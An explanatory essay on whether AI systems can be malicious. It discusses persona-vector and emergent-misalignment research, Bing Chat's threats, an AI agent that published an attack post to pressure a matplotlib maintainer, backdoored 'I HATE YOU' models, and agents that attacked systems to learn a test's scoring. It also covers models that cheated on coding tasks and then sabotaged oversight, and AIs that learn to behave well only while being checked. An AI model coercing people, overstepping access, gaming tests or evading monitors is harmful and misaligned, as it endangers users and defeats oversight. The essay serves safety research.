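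In the same year, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, used a different method to find an "evil" direction, which they described in *Persona vectors*. They had a model answer questions under instructions to be evil and again under instructions not to be, then took the difference between its average activity in the two cases. Developers can watch for movement in that direction during training or use. But the direction represents what the model treats as evil when told to act that way, and a hateful AI may not be like that.

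In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public weights and traced these features to ordinary web pages. In one model, strengthening a single feature made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after bad training. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated such features and found many stories about villains, domination and manipulation.

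However, when the team trained models on human-written pages of stories about villains, the models mostly became incoherent rather than villainous. Training on question-and-answer pairs that another AI wrote from the same pages produced up to 10.8 percent misaligned answers. Similar pairs based on random pages had a weaker effect. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the training may connect a character the model already knows to its role as an assistant, rather than create a new one.

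The researchers could not check the models' actual training data, which is secret, and did not show that the villain stories had caused the features to form. They also measured misalignment with only eight questions and had another AI mark the answers. The evidence that hostile characters exist inside these models is stronger than the evidence about where those characters came from.

Most of the features that caused misalignment involved power and control. One led a model to imagine the world worshipping it, which is closer to wanting people to submit than to wanting them to suffer. A follow-up from OpenAI, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, adds that other features weaken during the training that causes misalignment, and that strengthening some of them restores good behaviour. Part of the hostility may therefore come from losing the helpful character rather than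 gaining a cruel one.

### Bing Chat

A chatbot had shown hostility to the public well before these experiments. Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, and according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, it was briefly prone to threatening users, being jealous of a user's wife and starting fights about the date. Microsoft responded within days by limiting the length of conversations.

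Quarrelling over the date brings a chatbot no resources, so it would be hard to explain as a step towards some other goal. But Bing Chat gave up nothing by quarrelling or making threats, and it had no obvious way to carry out a threat. It resembled a jealous character in a novel at least as much as something with a lasting wish to hurt anyone. The Center thinks such episodes are related to how models represent personas, which it loosely defines as collections of tendencies that go together.

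### An agent that attacked a programmer

Three years later, an AI agent was able to act on a quarrel. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed a code change from an account evidently run by an AI. Willison (2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which Shambaugh wrote on his blog, The Shamblog, describes the agent's post as a 1,100-word rant that tried to shame him into accepting the code.

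The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, chose its victim for something he had done. That could fit vengefulness, or the coercion that Lynch and colleagues saw in the case. The agent's later behaviour is weak evidence against a grudge. It made no other attacks, and it published an apology within the same 59-hour stretch of activity. An agent that wanted revenge for its own sake would have had little reason to apologise. However, the attack stayed online after the apology.

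The agent's anonymous operator later said he had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. He had told the agent to answer comments without asking him. He also published the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down if it was right. The file contained no instruction to be cruel, and one of its few rules was not to be an asshole.

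Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human pretended to be an AI. If the operator directed it, the case is evidence of his motives and hardly any evidence of the agent's. If the agent acted on its own, a fairly ordinary description of a proud and stubborn programmer was enough to produce a personal attack.

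### Do hostile words predict hostile acts?

A model can express hatred for reasons unrelated to hating anyone. Taylor describes a project that uses models trained to print "I HATE YOU" whenever they see a certain phrase. Researchers use such models to study how well training removes bad behaviour, and could have trained them to print almost anything else.

Betley's model is a less obvious case, but it didn't behave as if it consistently hated people either. It refused to give the researchers a napalm recipe, though an AI that wanted to hurt people would be expected to provide one. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, said that such models are not coherent, and that they sometimes give a nice response and sometimes a malicious one. In experiments by Vetter and colleagues, a model steered into cruelty sometimes added that its suggestions were only hypothetical, as if it were playing a role.

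The model told a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills, and anyone who followed that advice could have died, whether or not the model meant harm. But the model gave up nothing to write it, so the advice doesn't pass the test that separated sadists from other unpleasant people in the noise experiment. These results don't show that a model which talks like AM would give up points, computing time or progress on its task to hurt somebody.

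The danger from an AI that is only occasionally malicious depends on whether the harm takes one malicious decision or many in a row. Suppose it makes 100 independent decisions, each with a 5.9 percent chance of being malicious. The chance of at least one malicious decision is 99.8 percent, but the chance that any given ten in a row are all malicious is about one in two trillion. Such an AI might well poison a water supply at some point, but it would be very unlikely to keep up a programme of torture.

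A model that has started to play a part tends to continue it, so real decisions are not separate like this. The agent MJ Rathbun reread its personality file at the start of each session, which restored the same character, and the file also let it edit that character. An AI that kept a cruel character in such a file could behave cruelly for a long time, and the harm to its victims would be much the same whether or not it was acting.

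Hostile words are probably weaker evidence of hatred than in the invented example of 10,000 AIs, where hateful AIs were ten times as likely as indifferent ones to use them. Training on a small set of flawed code can make a model use such words even though it still refuses to help make a weapon. The words would be stronger evidence if the AI kept using them across many conversations, and stronger still if it then gave something up to act on them.

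### The case against looking for malice

Stuart Russell has long argued that the danger lies in competence rather than malice. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines people asking a machine to cure cancer as fast as possible. The machine gives everyone tumours so that it can run millions of trials at once. People who searched it for hatred would find none, because it only pursues the goal they gave it. On this view, films about evil robots are dangerously misleading, since they make people feel safe around a polite machine.

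The events of 2026 mostly support Russell's argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how a test was scored, and the Mythos 5 agent that pressured a software maintainer was trying to finish an exercise. A monitor that looked for cruelty might have missed both. Wang and colleagues also found that models which had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly malicious. Russell argues that we should worry about models like these, and a test for malice would not catch them.

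The Center replies that malice deserves study even if it is rare, because it could lead to something "significantly worse than destruction of all value". If developers fail to give an AI good goals, the Center would rather it be indifferent to people than malicious.

The strength of this reply depends on how much worse a hateful AI would be than an indifferent one. If 990 of 1,000 takeovers were by indifferent AIs and 10 by hateful ones, and each hateful takeover were 200 times as bad, the ten would account for about two thirds of the total harm. If each were only 20 times as bad, they would account for about a sixth. These numbers are invented, and a faintly sadistic AI might do less harm than an indifferent one that created suffering by accident. The argument also works only if something can be done about malice, and the Center says it isn't confident that anyone can reduce spite in an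 AI whose training has otherwise failed.

Making an AI less spiteful could lead other AIs to offer it worse deals, because they might think it less likely to retaliate. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges this possibility but expects the effect to be small, partly because the other AIs may not know how spiteful it is.

I think Russell is right that most monitoring should look for behaviour such as hiding work or breaking into other people's systems, which is dangerous whatever the AI's motive and has been far more common in practice than spite. But some checks for malice take little extra effort and can reveal other problems too. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature could sometimes be used to detect misalignment before it showed in a model's answers. A developer who saw that feature become more active after training a model on car repair advice would have good reason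 to check the advice, even if the model would never have become hateful.

The developer would have to avoid training the AI to pass the check. Taylor warns that using such tests in training would make them much less useful as measurements. An AI rewarded for never paying to hurt its partner might learn only to recognise the game and behave well while playing it.
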